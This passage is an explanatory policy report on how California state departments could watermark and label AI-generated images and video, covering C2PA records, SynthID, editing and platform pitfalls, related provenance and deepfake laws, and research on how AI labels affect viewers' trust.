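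A detector also needs a threshold for how strong a signal must be before it reports a watermark. Lowering the threshold catches more damaged watermarks but produces more false alarms. Google's public SynthID checker reports only whether it detected a watermark, and Google concedes that in very rare cases the system reports one that was never there, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*.

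The two technologies can also work together, because the C2PA standard allows a watermark to hold an identifier for a stored copy of the record. If a platform strips the record from the wildfire video, software could read the identifier from the frames and fetch the copy. Someone has to keep those copies online, so the agency would need a hosting service or a state archive of its own.

### What happens when staff edit the video?

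The generator's file now contains a record and a watermark. An employee trims it, adds the agency's logo and a web address, and exports the result as a new file. These steps put both marks at risk.

Every edit changes the file's hash, so the original record no longer matches. Editing software that supports Content Credentials can write a new record that lists the edits and keeps the generator's record inside it as an "ingredient", so people can still see that the footage came from AI. Software without that support usually leaves the record out, often without warning the employee. Some programs that support the standard add the new record only if the employee turns on an export setting.

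The watermark does not depend on the hash, so trimming the video and adding a small logo will not normally remove it. Heavy compression and editing make it harder to detect, so the employee should export the video at high quality and leave further compression until the end. If the agency replaces the AI narration with a real firefighter's voice, the watermark in the original soundtrack is lost but the one in the pictures remains. Google's Gemini app can show this difference because it checks sound and pictures separately, according to Google's announcement of video checking.

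The agency should also keep the unedited file from the generator. If a later version loses its marks, staff can go back to that file instead of trying to work out where each shot came from.

### Who would sign for the state?

The signature on a file's record comes from the company whose software wrote the record, according to Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024), a draft extension to the C2PA standard. Unless the state arranges otherwise, a resident who opened the record of a fire agency's wildfire video would probably find the names of the AI company and the maker of the editing program, but not the name of the agency.

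Under the draft, an organisation can use its own digital credential to add an "identity assertion" stating its role in making the content. The fire agency could then appear as the publisher, even though a software company signed the rest of the record. The agency would need editing or publishing software that supports the extension.

Alternatively, the state could sign the whole record with its own certificate. Item 5 does not specify a signer, but CDT would be a natural choice because it already runs shared technology services. A single CDT signing service would be easier to secure than separate keys in dozens of departments, and each record could still name the department that published the video. But a thief who obtained CDT's key could sign fake videos in the name of the entire state government, so CDT would need a way to revoke the certificate quickly.

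Checking tools would trust the state's signature only if the certificate also came from an authority on their lists. C2PA now tests products and keeps a list of authorities that issue certificates for them. The state would have to put its own signing software through that process or buy a product that has already passed.

Some checkers can give misleading results when a state department signs a file. OpenAI's tool reports OpenAI credentials as "not detected" when the record comes from another organisation. If a department edited a ChatGPT image and signed the new version, the tool could return "not detected" for the record, though it might still find the SynthID watermark and identify the department as the issuer.

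Staff should sign after the last edit. If they sign the video and then correct a spelling mistake in the on-screen text, the signature no longer matches the file.

### What can go wrong on the website?

Many web publishing systems create smaller copies of each upload so that pages load quickly on phones. They may also save one frame of a video as a preview image. Visitors to the fire agency's page could therefore see several files, none of them the one that staff signed.

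If the system drops the record, a checker will report that there isn't one. If the system keeps the record but changes the video, the hash will no longer match and the record will look invalid. This is arguably worse, since a resident could mistake a compression error for tampering with an official safety video. OpenAI tells users not to treat an invalid record as reliable evidence of where a file came from.

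The simplest solution is to exempt the signed video from automatic processing. If the file is too large for that, the agency can make the smaller copies first and then sign each one. It could also offer the signed original as a download beside the player. The preview picture needs its own record, although it may still contain the video's watermark.

An employee should then download the video from the live page and run it through a checker. Testing the copy saved on an office computer would miss any damage the website did to the mark.

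### What survives on social media?

The agency then uploads the same video to a social media account. Platforms typically convert uploads into their own formats, and many discard the record when they do. Until California's requirements for large platforms take effect in January 2027, the agency should assume the record will not reach viewers.

The SynthID watermark is more likely to survive because it is in the frames. The platform's compression could still weaken it, particularly in a low-resolution copy. If another user then records the video from a phone screen and posts a short excerpt, the watermark has to survive further damage.

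A label in the picture is more dependable on social media. The agency should also turn on the platform's AI disclosure, if it has one, and put the words "AI-generated video" and a link to the original in the post. Reposts may drop the post's text, so the text can't replace the label in the picture. As with the website, an employee should check what the platform published.

### How should the agency label the video?

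The label "AI-generated video" should stay on screen for all 30 seconds, because viewers may join halfway through or see only an excerpt. The top of the frame is a better place than the bottom, where captions and the platform's buttons could cover it. The label should be far enough from the edge that an ordinary crop doesn't remove it.

A label in the pixels doesn't help someone who can't see it. State websites have to be accessible to people with disabilities, and the California Web Standards' *Website Accessibility Certification* (2025) gives the usual benchmark, level AA of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines 2.1. The guidelines require captions for recorded video with sound and an audio description of important visual information. They also require a minimum contrast between text and background, normally 4.5 to 1, which white letters over pale smoke would not reach.

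For the wildfire video, the narrator could open with "This video was made with AI", and the captions would include that sentence. The notice should also appear as ordinary text beside the player so that screen readers can read it aloud to blind users. Captions alone aren't enough, since viewers can turn them off.

Still images need alternative text, a short description that screen readers use in place of the picture. The text for the preview image might read "AI-generated image of a homeowner clearing dry brush beside a house". If it described only the homeowner, blind visitors would miss the AI disclosure that sighted visitors can see.

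### How could a resident check it?

A resident who doubts the video needs a copy to check it, which is another reason for the agency to offer a download. Google opened its SynthID Detector website to the public on 6 October 2026. Users who sign in can upload videos in MP4, among other formats. The site identifies which segments of a video contain a watermark, so it could distinguish AI-made shots from real footage in the same film. For a still image, it reports only whether there is a watermark, according to Rijo. Google's *SynthID Detector* describes a 2025 test version that also indicated the areas of an image most likely to contain one.

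The Gemini app is another option. It accepts videos of up to 90 seconds and 100 megabytes, so the wildfire video should fit. Users can also check Content Credentials on Gemini's website and in its Android app. OpenAI's public checker would not work because it accepts only images and audio.

None of these services covers every generator. Google's site recognises watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean technology company Kakao. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists Apple as a future partner. If the agency used a different company's tool, the site might find no watermark even in an unedited AI-made video. The agency should name the generator in the text beside the player and link to a checker that recognises its watermark.

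A SynthID check can't confirm that the fire agency published the video. For that, the resident needs a state signature or the copy on the official website.

Departments can use the same checkers, but not easily for large collections. Google bans automated bulk checking on its site. OpenAI lets organisations build its checker into their own systems, but that service strictly limits the number of requests and doesn't accept video either. CDT would have to arrange something else to audit thousands of videos automatically.

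### What if an advertising agency makes the video?

The fire agency might instead hire an advertising agency and receive only a finished film. A clause in the Administrative Manual requires some contractors to give notice of their use of GenAI, but it probably wouldn't apply to an ordinary advertising contract.

As of February 2025, the manual required state bodies to put the clause in all solicitations and contracts for "IT and telecommunication goods and services". An advertising campaign is normally neither, so the advertising agency would not have to give notice unless the department chose to add the clause. If a web design firm made the same video while rebuilding the department's website, the clause would probably apply, because that is an IT contract. The state clarified the purchasing chapter in November 2025, and the clause's wording may have changed.

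Even in an IT contract, the clause doesn't cover every use of GenAI. A contractor must notify the state in writing if it intends to provide GenAI "as a deliverable". The State of California's toolkit defines GenAI as pretrained models that can generate content, so a model that generates videos would count. A finished video probably wouldn't, because the department receives only the model's output.

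The contractor must also give notice if it uses GenAI for work that "materially impacts" a state system, the risk to the state or the performance of the contract. The wildfire video might meet the test for risk. If it showed a homeowner mowing dry grass on a hot afternoon, when a blade that strikes a stone can start a fire, people who followed the example could be hurt and the state's reputation could suffer. The manual's examples of material risk include using GenAI to help make decisions that affect public safety, although a video is not quite a decision.

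The test for contract performance depends partly on whether a person reviews the contractor's AI output. The manual's example is drafting "reports or other deliverables without human review". Delivering the generator's video unchecked would come close to that example, but a contractor that reviewed every shot would have a good argument that no notice was necessary. An AI-made clip of a family at a state park would probably meet none of the tests if a person had checked it. Item 5 covers that clip however harmless it is, so a department that relied on the notice clause would miss some files that need a mark.

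A separate rule does cover advertising contracts. Before awarding any contract, including one outside IT, a state body must complete a GenAI risk assessment unless an exemption applies. The toolkit's category of "incidental" GenAI purchases covers any type of procurement in which a supplier uses GenAI for part of a larger job. But because the department completes the assessment before the work begins, it may not learn about an AI tool that the advertising agency adopts two months later, especially if the contract doesn't require notice. The exemptions include mandatory services from the Office of State Publishing, the state's printer, so some AI-made illustrations in official leaflets could avoid the assessment.

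Neither the notice clause nor the assessment requires a contractor to watermark anything, so the department would have to include that requirement in the contract. It could require the advertising agency to list every AI-made or AI-altered shot, leave hidden marks in place, and hand over the generator's original files with the finished film. Without those files, the department could still add a visible label and sign the film, but it would have to rely on the advertising agency to say which shots were real.

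## How does the order fit with California's other provenance and deepfake laws?

California's other rules on synthetic media mostly bind private companies and individuals. Its provenance laws require companies to add marks to AI-made content, preserve them and show them to the public. Its deepfake laws target particular harms, such as fake sexual images of real people, and several let the victim sue. A state department has almost no duties under the provenance laws, but its marks will reach people on social media only if those laws work. A few of the deepfake laws could make a department liable, and a watermark would not be a defence.

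### What happens to a marked video on a large platform?

Newsom signed AB 853 in October 2025 to extend the AI Transparency Act beyond the companies that make GenAI. *AB 2713* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, summarises the Legislature's plan as labelling all GenAI content "fake" and much real content "real", then displaying those labels online. "Fake" poorly describes much of what a department might publish, such as an AI-made drawing of a real evacuation procedure.

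The display duties begin on 1 January 2027. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025), they apply to social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and stand-alone search engines with more than two million unique monthly users. A department's website is none of these, however many visitors it has, so the department doesn't violate AB 853 if its publishing system discards a file's provenance record.

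Newsom signed a second bill, AB 2713, on 30 September 2026. It rewrote the platforms' duties but kept the start date. Under the final text, published by CalMatters (2026), a platform must detect provenance data and show users whether the data identifies the content as AI-generated, substantially altered by AI or captured by a camera or recorder. It must also name the system or device and disclose whether there is a digital signature. Users must be able to inspect the data on the platform, through a link or by downloading it. As far as is technically feasible, the platform also may not knowingly strip the data or signature.

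AB 2713 began as a response to copyright owners' fears that AB 853's download option would encourage piracy. Platforms can now offer a download of the provenance data without the video, in a format that people can't easily attach to something else. The bill also extended the ban on stripping provenance data to files that users download from the platform. The Governor's Office summary, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), describes a measure "prohibiting the deletion of a digital watermark". If that refers to AB 2713, the description is too broad, because the ban applies only to large platforms and AB 853 already contained most of it.

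SB 1000, which Newsom signed the same day, changed the definition of provenance data but not the platform section. Under the enacted text from CalMatters, the data must now be in a format compliant or interoperable with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. Content Credentials should qualify, but SynthID alone may not, because it is Google's own technology, even though several other companies now use it. If CDT recommended only an invisible watermark, platforms might have no duty to look for it.

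Suppose the state fire agency uploads its wildfire video to a large platform in February 2027 with the Content Credentials intact. Viewers should be able to learn there that AI made the video and which generator the agency used. If an editing program had already removed the credentials, the platform could have nothing to show, since the law doesn't require it to determine on its own whether a video is AI-made. AB 2713 may help if a watermark in the video points to a stored copy of the credentials. The 2025 text covered data "embedded into or attached to" content, and the new text adds data "otherwise associated with" it, which could include that copy.

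Viewers may still not see the agency's name. The right to inspect covers "system provenance data", which excludes anything that people could reasonably associate with a particular user, here the agency. The platform must disclose that a signature exists, but the list of required information doesn't include the signer. A more general duty to show the content's "origin" could cover the signer's name, but the agency should put its name in the picture rather than rely on that.

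### Model-hosting sites

From 1 January 2027, sites that host AI models for download may not knowingly offer a GenAI system that doesn't add the Act's hidden marks. SB 1000 indirectly widened this duty by removing the million-user threshold, so a host can no longer easily argue that a small image model doesn't need marks. A department that downloads an open-source image model next year should therefore be more likely to get one that marks its output, though its staff could still switch the marking off.

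A department could also become a host by posting its own image model for download. The definition of a host covers any "internet website or application" that offers such downloads, with no minimum audience, and doesn't use the word "person". The attorney general is still unlikely to sue, and the Act's daily penalties don't seem to apply to hosts, because the penalty clause names only providers, platforms and device makers.

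An earlier version of AB 853 would also have banned software and online services designed mainly to remove hidden marks, but the Legislature dropped that ban before passing the bill. AB 853 therefore does not prohibit people from removing the marks from a state agency's image and uploading the unmarked copy, or companies from supplying the tools to do it.

### Can a department prove that a photograph is real?

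Item 5 of the order doesn't cover authentic photographs, but AB 853 will help with them. From 1 January 2028, makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders must offer a hidden mark that records the manufacturer, the device's name and version, and the time and date, and must switch it on by default. These duties apply only where meeting them is technically feasible and compliant with widely adopted specifications. The Senate Judiciary Committee described the aim as creating "a paper trail of authenticity" in its analysis of an earlier version of the bill.

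If a transport department photographs a damaged bridge with a new camera in 2028, the camera's mark would support the department's claim that a camera took the picture on a particular day. It would not show who held the camera or where they stood. Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) suggests that such devices will record "when, where, and how" content originated, but location isn't on the statute's list. A camera could also mark a photograph of a screen that displays an AI-made bridge. To show that the photograph is official, the department would need to add its own signature or keep the original on its website.

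Most official photographs will lack these marks for years, so a missing mark is not evidence that a state photograph is fake. The duty applies only to devices that a manufacturer "first produced" for sale in California on or after 1 January 2028. The Legislature added the word "first" during drafting, which suggests that an older model is exempt even if the manufacturer keeps making it.

A 2024 bill, AB 3211, would have made that mistake more likely. The version in LegiScan's *Bill Text* would have required platforms to label content "unknown provenance" when they couldn't detect its provenance data, and to make the uploader disclose whether it was synthetic. Many ordinary state photographs would have received the "unknown provenance" label.

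AB 3050, another failed bill from 2024, was closer to item 5 because it would have had CDT set watermark standards. But CDT would have set them by regulation, which has the force of law, unlike the guidance in item 5.

### Election deepfakes

California passed three election deepfake laws in 2024, and only the narrowest remains in force.

AB 2839 banned people from knowingly distributing certain "materially deceptive" election content with malice. It applied for 120 days before an election and, in some cases, 60 days afterwards, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. The ban covered realistic fakes likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, and fakes of election officials, ballots and voting machines that could falsely undermine confidence in the result. Anyone who received the content could sue for damages. Satire was lawful only with a disclaimer.

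Judge John Mendez struck the law down on 29 August 2025 in *Kohls v Bonta* and issued a permanent injunction. The plaintiffs' lawyers, on their page about the case, describe the injunction as covering the plaintiffs, so it may not formally protect everyone else. But the state would struggle to enforce a law that a federal court has found entirely unconstitutional.

AB 2655 applied to platforms with at least a million California users. Platforms had to let users report deceptive election content, respond within 36 hours, and remove or label content that met the law's tests, according to X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026). Candidates and officials could sue to force a platform to act. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Mendez ruled that AB 2655 violated Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, which protects platforms from liability for what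 their users post. He entered judgment against the law the same day.

The state appealed on 19 September 2025. According to X Corp., an opposing party in the case, the state argues that AB 2655 doesn't punish editorial choices because it leaves platforms no choice about content that meets its tests. X replies that Section 230 forbids the state from taking that choice away. X has the simpler argument, since deciding whether to remove a user's post is close to the centre of what Section 230 protects. Both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026. The briefs concern AB 2655, so the ruling on AB 2839 appears to stand.

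The third law, AB 2355, requires campaign committees to put clear disclosures on campaign material that AI has altered. The Fair Political Practices Commission enforces it. The Assembly committee's April 2026 list of blocked laws doesn't include AB 2355. State departments shouldn't be making campaign advertisements, because California law bars them from campaigning with public money.

### When could a department be liable for a deepfake?

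Under California's Government Claims Act, a public body is liable for an injury only if a statute makes it liable. The Act itself makes public bodies liable for what employees do as part of their jobs, if the employee would also be liable. A victim may therefore be able to sue a department over an employee's deepfake even when the deepfake law doesn't mention public agencies.

Sexual deepfakes are the least likely to raise this problem. SB 926 made it a crime to create and distribute realistic ones that cause serious distress. SB 981 requires social media platforms to block reported images while they investigate, and to remove them permanently if they confirm the report (Governor of California, 2024). People depicted in such material can also sue those who make or share it without consent. AB 621, signed in October 2025 (Governor of California, 2025), extended this liability to some who knowingly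 help deepfake pornography services operate. A disclaimer that the image is fake is no defence. A state employee who made one could face prosecution, but the department would rarely be liable, because making such images would not normally be part of the employee's job.

Copied voices and faces are a more realistic risk. AB 2602 covers contracts for "digital replicas" of performers, and the National Law Review's *California Governor Signs 18 AI Bills into Law* (2024) reports that these contracts need a "reasonably specific description" of the planned use. If the fire agency's contractor wanted to clone an actor's voice for later videos, a vague clause allowing "any future use" might be unenforceable. AB 1836 requires consent for AI replicas of dead celebrities, with exceptions for certain expressive works, according to AGORA's *California AB 1836* (2024). A road safety video that cloned a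 dead film star's voice would probably need consent from whoever holds the star's rights.

SB 1111, another of the bills from 30 September 2026, goes further. Existing law let people sue anyone who knowingly used their voice or likeness without consent for certain purposes, such as advertising a product. The bill adds digital replicas to that law and to the criminal law on false impersonation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1111*. The committee's version also removed a legal presumption that had protected employers when unauthorised images of staff appeared only incidentally in an advertisement.

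The advertising part of SB 1111 probably wouldn't apply to a wildfire safety video, which doesn't sell anything, but it could apply to a California State Lottery advertisement with a cloned celebrity. According to CalMatters' *SB 1111* (2026), the civil claim can be brought against "any person", but it isn't clear whether this includes a state agency. The celebrity could instead try to hold the agency liable for the acts of the employees who made the advertisement.

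The impersonation part of SB 1111 also helps with fakes made by outsiders, which item 5 doesn't address. A stranger who clones the fire chief's voice to order a false evacuation could now face prosecution for impersonating the chief. But because the law protects real people, it may not apply to someone who fakes a notice from the department without copying a particular official.

### AI performers in advertisements

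SB 1050 is the private-sector rule that most resembles item 5, because it requires a label even when nobody has copied a real person. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers* (2026) says the law applies to video and audio advertisements that use AI-generated performers to sell a product or service. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) adds that the performer must feature "prominently", seem human and not be identifiable as a specific real person. The law also covers voiceovers.

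The performers' union SAG-AFTRA sponsored the bill to protect consumers and its members' work. Advertisers opposed it as a severe burden on "ordinary commercial speech", according to MediaPost's *Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026). The objection has some force for a company that uses an AI voice to read its opening hours, since few customers care whose voice it is.

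SB 1050 probably doesn't require a label on an invented AI firefighter in a state safety video, because the video isn't selling anything. It could apply to an AI presenter who promotes lottery tickets. But Frankfurt Kurnit notes that the law relies on California's existing False Advertising Law and Unfair Competition Law, and an agency might be able to break the labelling rule without facing a lawsuit, since public agencies have escaped such claims before. In 2005 a California appeal court held that animal rights campaigners couldn't sue the state's milk advisory board under the Unfair Competition Law over its "happy cows" advertisements, because the board wasn't a "person" under that law. Item 5 covers the video part of the lottery advertisement whether or not it sells anything.

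### Harm and method

Most of the deepfake laws depend on a picture's effect on someone. AB 2839 covered pictures that would deceive a reasonable person and hurt a candidate. The sexual deepfake and replica laws depend on whether the person shown consented. Item 5 depends on how the picture was made, except perhaps where "significantly manipulated" also covers edits made without AI.

A picture can therefore fall under one set of rules and not the other. An AI-made cartoon of a family on a benefits page harms nobody, so no deepfake law applies, but item 5 covers it. A realistic fake of a candidate taking a bribe could have violated AB 2839 even if someone had made it by hand in ordinary editing software, because that law covered any media "digitally created or modified". AB 2655 was also more precise than item 5 about small edits, excluding minor changes that "do not significantly change the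 perceived contents or meaning". CDT could borrow that wording even though the law is blocked.

Marking the picture is enough to comply with item 5, but under the sexual deepfake and replica laws, the person shown can still sue over a well-labelled fake. A department that follows CDT's guidance perfectly still needs consent before it clones anyone's voice.

### Why the state can label its own pictures more easily

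The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel private speech as well as to silence it. California argued in *Kohls* that AB 2839 left room for satire because a satirist could add a disclaimer. Mendez held that the required disclaimer imposed an "undue burden" and would "kill the joke". He also found that the law treated speech differently according to its topic, viewpoint and speaker. For example, it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that flattered one. He accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest, but not that the law was the least restrictive way to do it.

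Other states have had similar trouble. *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* (Hansen, September 2026) reports that a federal judge ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking Montana's law on election deepfakes.

However, a district court refused to block a California law that makes AI companies disclose what is in their training data, and xAI appealed, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Courts tend to be more tolerant of laws that require a business to disclose plain facts about its product than of laws that regulate political speech, so SB 1050 is easier to defend than AB 2839. The AI Transparency Act's hidden marks are easier still to defend because viewers can't see them, so they don't interfere with humor.

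Item 5 avoids most of this difficulty because the state would be labelling its own speech. The government can favour one viewpoint over another in its own messages, so it can certainly add "AI-generated" to a picture of a flooded road. A department can also require a contractor to label pictures made for the state. Its legal position would be weaker if it made the contractor label unrelated work for private clients, or told employees to label pictures on their personal accounts, but item 5 requires neither.

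### The rules side by side

| Law | Who is bound | Content | Duty | Enforcer | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 5 of the order | CDT | AI-generated or significantly manipulated images and video from state departments | Issue guidance on watermarks | No outside enforcer | Due 28 July 2026 |
| AI Transparency Act, rules for GenAI makers | Makers of publicly accessible GenAI systems | AI-made or AI-altered images, video and audio | Add hidden marks and offer a free checking tool | Attorney general, city attorneys, county counsel | 2 August 2026 |
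| AB 853 and AB 2713 | Large online platforms | Content with standard provenance data | Detect and show the data, and don't knowingly strip it | Same as above | 1 January 2027 |
| AB 853 | Sites that offer AI models for download | GenAI systems | Don't knowingly offer systems that omit the marks | Same as above | 1 January 2027 |
| AB 853 | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Photographs, video and audio | Add hidden marks by default | Same as above | 1 January 2028 |
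| AB 2655 | Large online platforms | Deceptive election content | Remove or label it | Candidates, election officials and other officials | Blocked, on appeal as of March 2026 |
| AB 2839 | People and groups that distribute election content | Deceptive election content | Don't distribute it; label satire | Anyone who receives it, among others | Blocked since October 2024 |
| AB 2355 | Campaign committees | AI-made or AI-altered political advertisements | Add a disclosure | Fair Political Practices Commission | 1 January 2025 |
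| SB 926, SB 981 and AB 621 | People who make or share the images, platforms, and some who assist | Sexual deepfakes | Don't make or share them without consent; remove reported images | Mainly prosecutors and the people shown | 2025, with AB 621 from 2026 |
| AB 2602 | Parties to performers' contracts | Digital replicas of performers | Describe the planned use | Performers, who can contest the clause | 1 January 2025 |
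| AB 1836 | Users of dead celebrities' likenesses | Digital replicas | Get consent | Holders of the celebrity's rights | 1 January 2025 |
| SB 1050 | Advertisers | Advertisements with prominent AI performers | Add a clear disclosure | Those who can sue under the false advertising laws | Signed 16 September 2026 |
| SB 1111 | Any person | Digital replicas used commercially without consent or to impersonate someone | Don't use them that way | The person copied, and prosecutors | Signed 30 September 2026 |

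## Does marking official AI images limit misinformation?

Marking official AI images probably limits misinformation a little, because it makes people less likely to mistake a department's AI-generated illustration for a photograph. It does very little to stop people outside the government from faking state notices.

A mark can improve what a resident believes only if someone applies it, it survives until the resident sees the picture, and the resident notices it, understands it and draws the right conclusion. If each of these five steps worked for 80% of the people who got past the previous one, the mark would help only about a third of residents (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80% is just an example, since researchers have mostly studied one or two steps at a time.

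### Which generators add marks, and do the marks last?

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used image generators by asking each for two images, one of a PhD student and one a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They found hidden marks in the output of 19 generators (38%) and visible labels in the output of 9 (18%). Five of the 19 marked only some of their images, and five of the 9 let users remove the visible label.

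Eight of the ten systems from companies that ran their own models added hidden marks, compared with 11 of the other 40. Apps built on another company's model often lacked the marks that company added in its own product. A department that buys directly from a large AI company will therefore probably get marked images, but one that buys a specialised design app may not. The share of generators with marks has probably risen since the survey, because the AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026.

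Even when a generator adds a mark, it is hard to know how long the mark will last. In a study for the European Commission, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, Fritz (2026) concluded that no technique works in every context. Researchers have no shared benchmark for watermarks, so buyers can't easily compare developers' durability figures. Fritz could not assess SynthID's method for images and video because Google had published too little about it when he finished the study in October 2025.

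Fritz reported that VideoSeal, an open-source video watermark, survived compression better than watermarks designed for still images, though extreme warping weakened it. Many systems still fail when heavy compression is combined with a change in the picture's shape, which is roughly what happens when someone films a screen with a phone and posts the result.

Some of the clearest published figures are for text. In *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) used the text version of SynthID to watermark five passages. The detector recognised four of the originals but none of the ten paraphrased or summarised versions. The test shows that ordinary rewriting can remove a text watermark even when no one is trying to remove it. Image watermarks should last longer because images have much more room for a hidden signal.

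### Do people notice the label and understand it?

People need software to detect a hidden mark, so the experiments on noticing and belief test visible labels. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with 18 people from the United States and the European Union. Many participants had not noticed AI labels, even on platforms that already used them.

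Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults a news article with either a news agency photograph or a similar AI-made image, with or without a credit or label. Participants later recalled the picture's origin poorly, and many thought the real photograph was AI-made. Labels did little to correct these mistakes. Participants who thought the picture was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter or rate the outlet highly, even when the photograph was real. Some may have suspected AI because they already distrusted the outlet, so the belief may not explain the whole difference.

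People who do notice an "AI-generated" label often take it to mean "false". Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested this with 1,354 people, about half from the United States and half from the EU. Each judged 24 social media posts that combined true or false claims with real photographs or AI-made images. One group saw no labels, a second saw "AI-Generated" on every AI-made image, and a third saw the same label with some deliberate labeling mistakes. The table shows how the labels changed participants' answers and gives a similar official case for each kind of post.

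| Post | Similar official case | Effect of labels on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI-made image | A stranger's fake picture of a dam failure, if it has a label | 84.9% correct with a label, 82.1% without |
| True claim, AI-made image | A department's storm notice with an AI-made picture | Fewer correct |
| False claim, real photograph | An old flood photograph that someone presents as new | Fewer correct |
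| True claim, real photograph | A department's ordinary news photograph | No clear change |

Participants seem to have treated the label as a verdict on the claim. If labels had made them think harder, their answers should have improved for every kind of post, or at least for all the labelled ones. Instead, they were slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones with labels, scoring 0.41 against 0.47 without them on a scale where zero means guessing. That difference was barely statistically significant.

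Participants were also suspicious of the labels. In the group where every label was correct, 67% said they had noticed unlabeled AI-made images. But the posts came from accounts with blurred names, so people might react differently to a label from a state agency they know.

### How much do labels change belief and sharing?

In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed each of 7,579 Americans one post with an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. In the first of two experiments, an "AI-Generated" label reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 44th percentile. "Manipulated" reduced belief by 0.27 standard deviations and "False" by 0.23. In the second experiment, a label stating that the image was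 AI-generated and could mislead people had the largest effect, reducing belief by 0.34.

Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether participants said they would share or otherwise engage with the post. People share posts because they find them funny or relevant, not only because they believe them.

*No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation* (Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,018 people in the Netherlands saw false AI-made images about climate change and immigration. The researchers compared AI labels, fact-check labels and community notes, which are corrections that users write. They found no significant overall difference between the three and concluded that labelling has limited impact. Community notes worked best for immigration, especially among people with strong anti-migrant views.

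All the images in the American and Dutch experiments were misleading, whereas a department's pictures normally accompany true messages. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two more relevant experiments, with 11,044 people, in which labels on AI-made images reduced people's belief in political news posts and their willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. A label on an evacuation notice could therefore correct a mistake about the picture but also make some residents doubt the warning.

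Research on text is more reassuring. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested messages about four policy topics, including geoengineering and college athletes' pay, and found that labelling them as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a British experiment, found that a label on an article about a public policy made it seem less accurate but did not reduce support for the policy. Residents might likewise rate a labelled notice as less credible and still follow its advice.

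### Do unlabelled pictures seem more real?

Labelling some pictures seems to make the others look slightly more authentic. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six with real photographs and six with images that AI had made or altered. In two of the three groups, half of the AI images had a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". The "AI-generated" label reduced the perceived authenticity of the images it marked by 0.27 standard deviations, and the "Misleading" label by 0.28. Unlabelled images gained 0.057, about a fifth as much.

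Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels on other images made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs, and *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports the same kind of effect. They noted that an earlier study of text headlines had found no such effect. The effect is therefore fairly well supported for images, but it is small.

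Greater trust in unlabelled images could even help departments. In the German experiment, the gain in trust was statistically significant for real photographs but not for unlabelled AI images, although the sample was too small to show that the two differed. If departments label every AI-made picture, residents will be right to trust their unlabelled ones a little more. But guidance that covers only the governor's departments would leave AI-made pictures from county sheriffs or the secretary of state unlabelled, and those pictures could gain credibility they don't deserve.

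### What happens when a government agency discloses AI?

The closest evidence on official messages is *The Disclosure Dilemma*, a study by Long, Oyewole and colleagues. In December 2024, they showed 1,500 American adults four health posts from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Some participants saw the notice "This message was generated by AI" with each post, and others learned this only after seeing all four. The rest saw a notice that AI had edited the message, a denial that the agency had used AI, or nothing about AI.

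Disclosing AI use up front made the posts less credible, and participants retained 17% less of the information. It also reduced trust in the agency, but disclosing it later reduced trust more. Participants who saw no disclosure did not suspect AI, so an agency could gain in the short term by not disclosing it, but it would lose more if someone later found out.

As far as the researchers knew, the CDC had made all four posts without AI, so the experiment measured the effect of the label separately from any flaws in AI-made content. But the label applied to the whole message. A department that labels only a picture and makes clear that its staff wrote the advice may lose less credibility. Long and colleagues cite earlier research on news headlines in which the penalty disappeared once readers learned that AI had only helped with the text.

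Giving a reason for using AI may also help. *Perceived Legitimacy Matters* (Li and Lu, 2026) tested AI-made news images on 1,171 people. The images reduced trust in news organisations compared with real photographs, whatever the disclosure, but people responded better when the outlet said it had used AI to protect victims' privacy than when it cited costs or gave a simple disclaimer. A department could honestly give the privacy reason for an image in a leaflet on domestic violence, but not for a picture of a flooded road that it made with AI just to save money.

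Part of the problem is that many people object to governments using AI in their communications at all. PR Daily's *Government communicators think most Americans trust government info* cites a survey in which 61% of the public said governments should not do so. Fulcrum's *Rethinking GenAI Visuals in Government Communications* reports that agencies' AI-made visuals in Singapore and Malaysia drew complaints about their quality and intent. Where a suitable real photograph exists, using it avoids both the objection and the need for a label.

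### What about people who fake official pictures?

The main objection to item 5 is that people who fake official content won't follow state guidance. Someone could generate a picture of a breached dam, add the state seal and post it with a false evacuation order. That picture would carry no mark, even if CDT's guidance led the state to mark every harmless cartoon it publishes. Fritz makes a similar point about plain metadata labels, which suit publishers who cooperate but are trivially easy for others to remove or falsify. If residents learn that the state labels its AI-made pictures, the unlabelled fake might look slightly more genuine.

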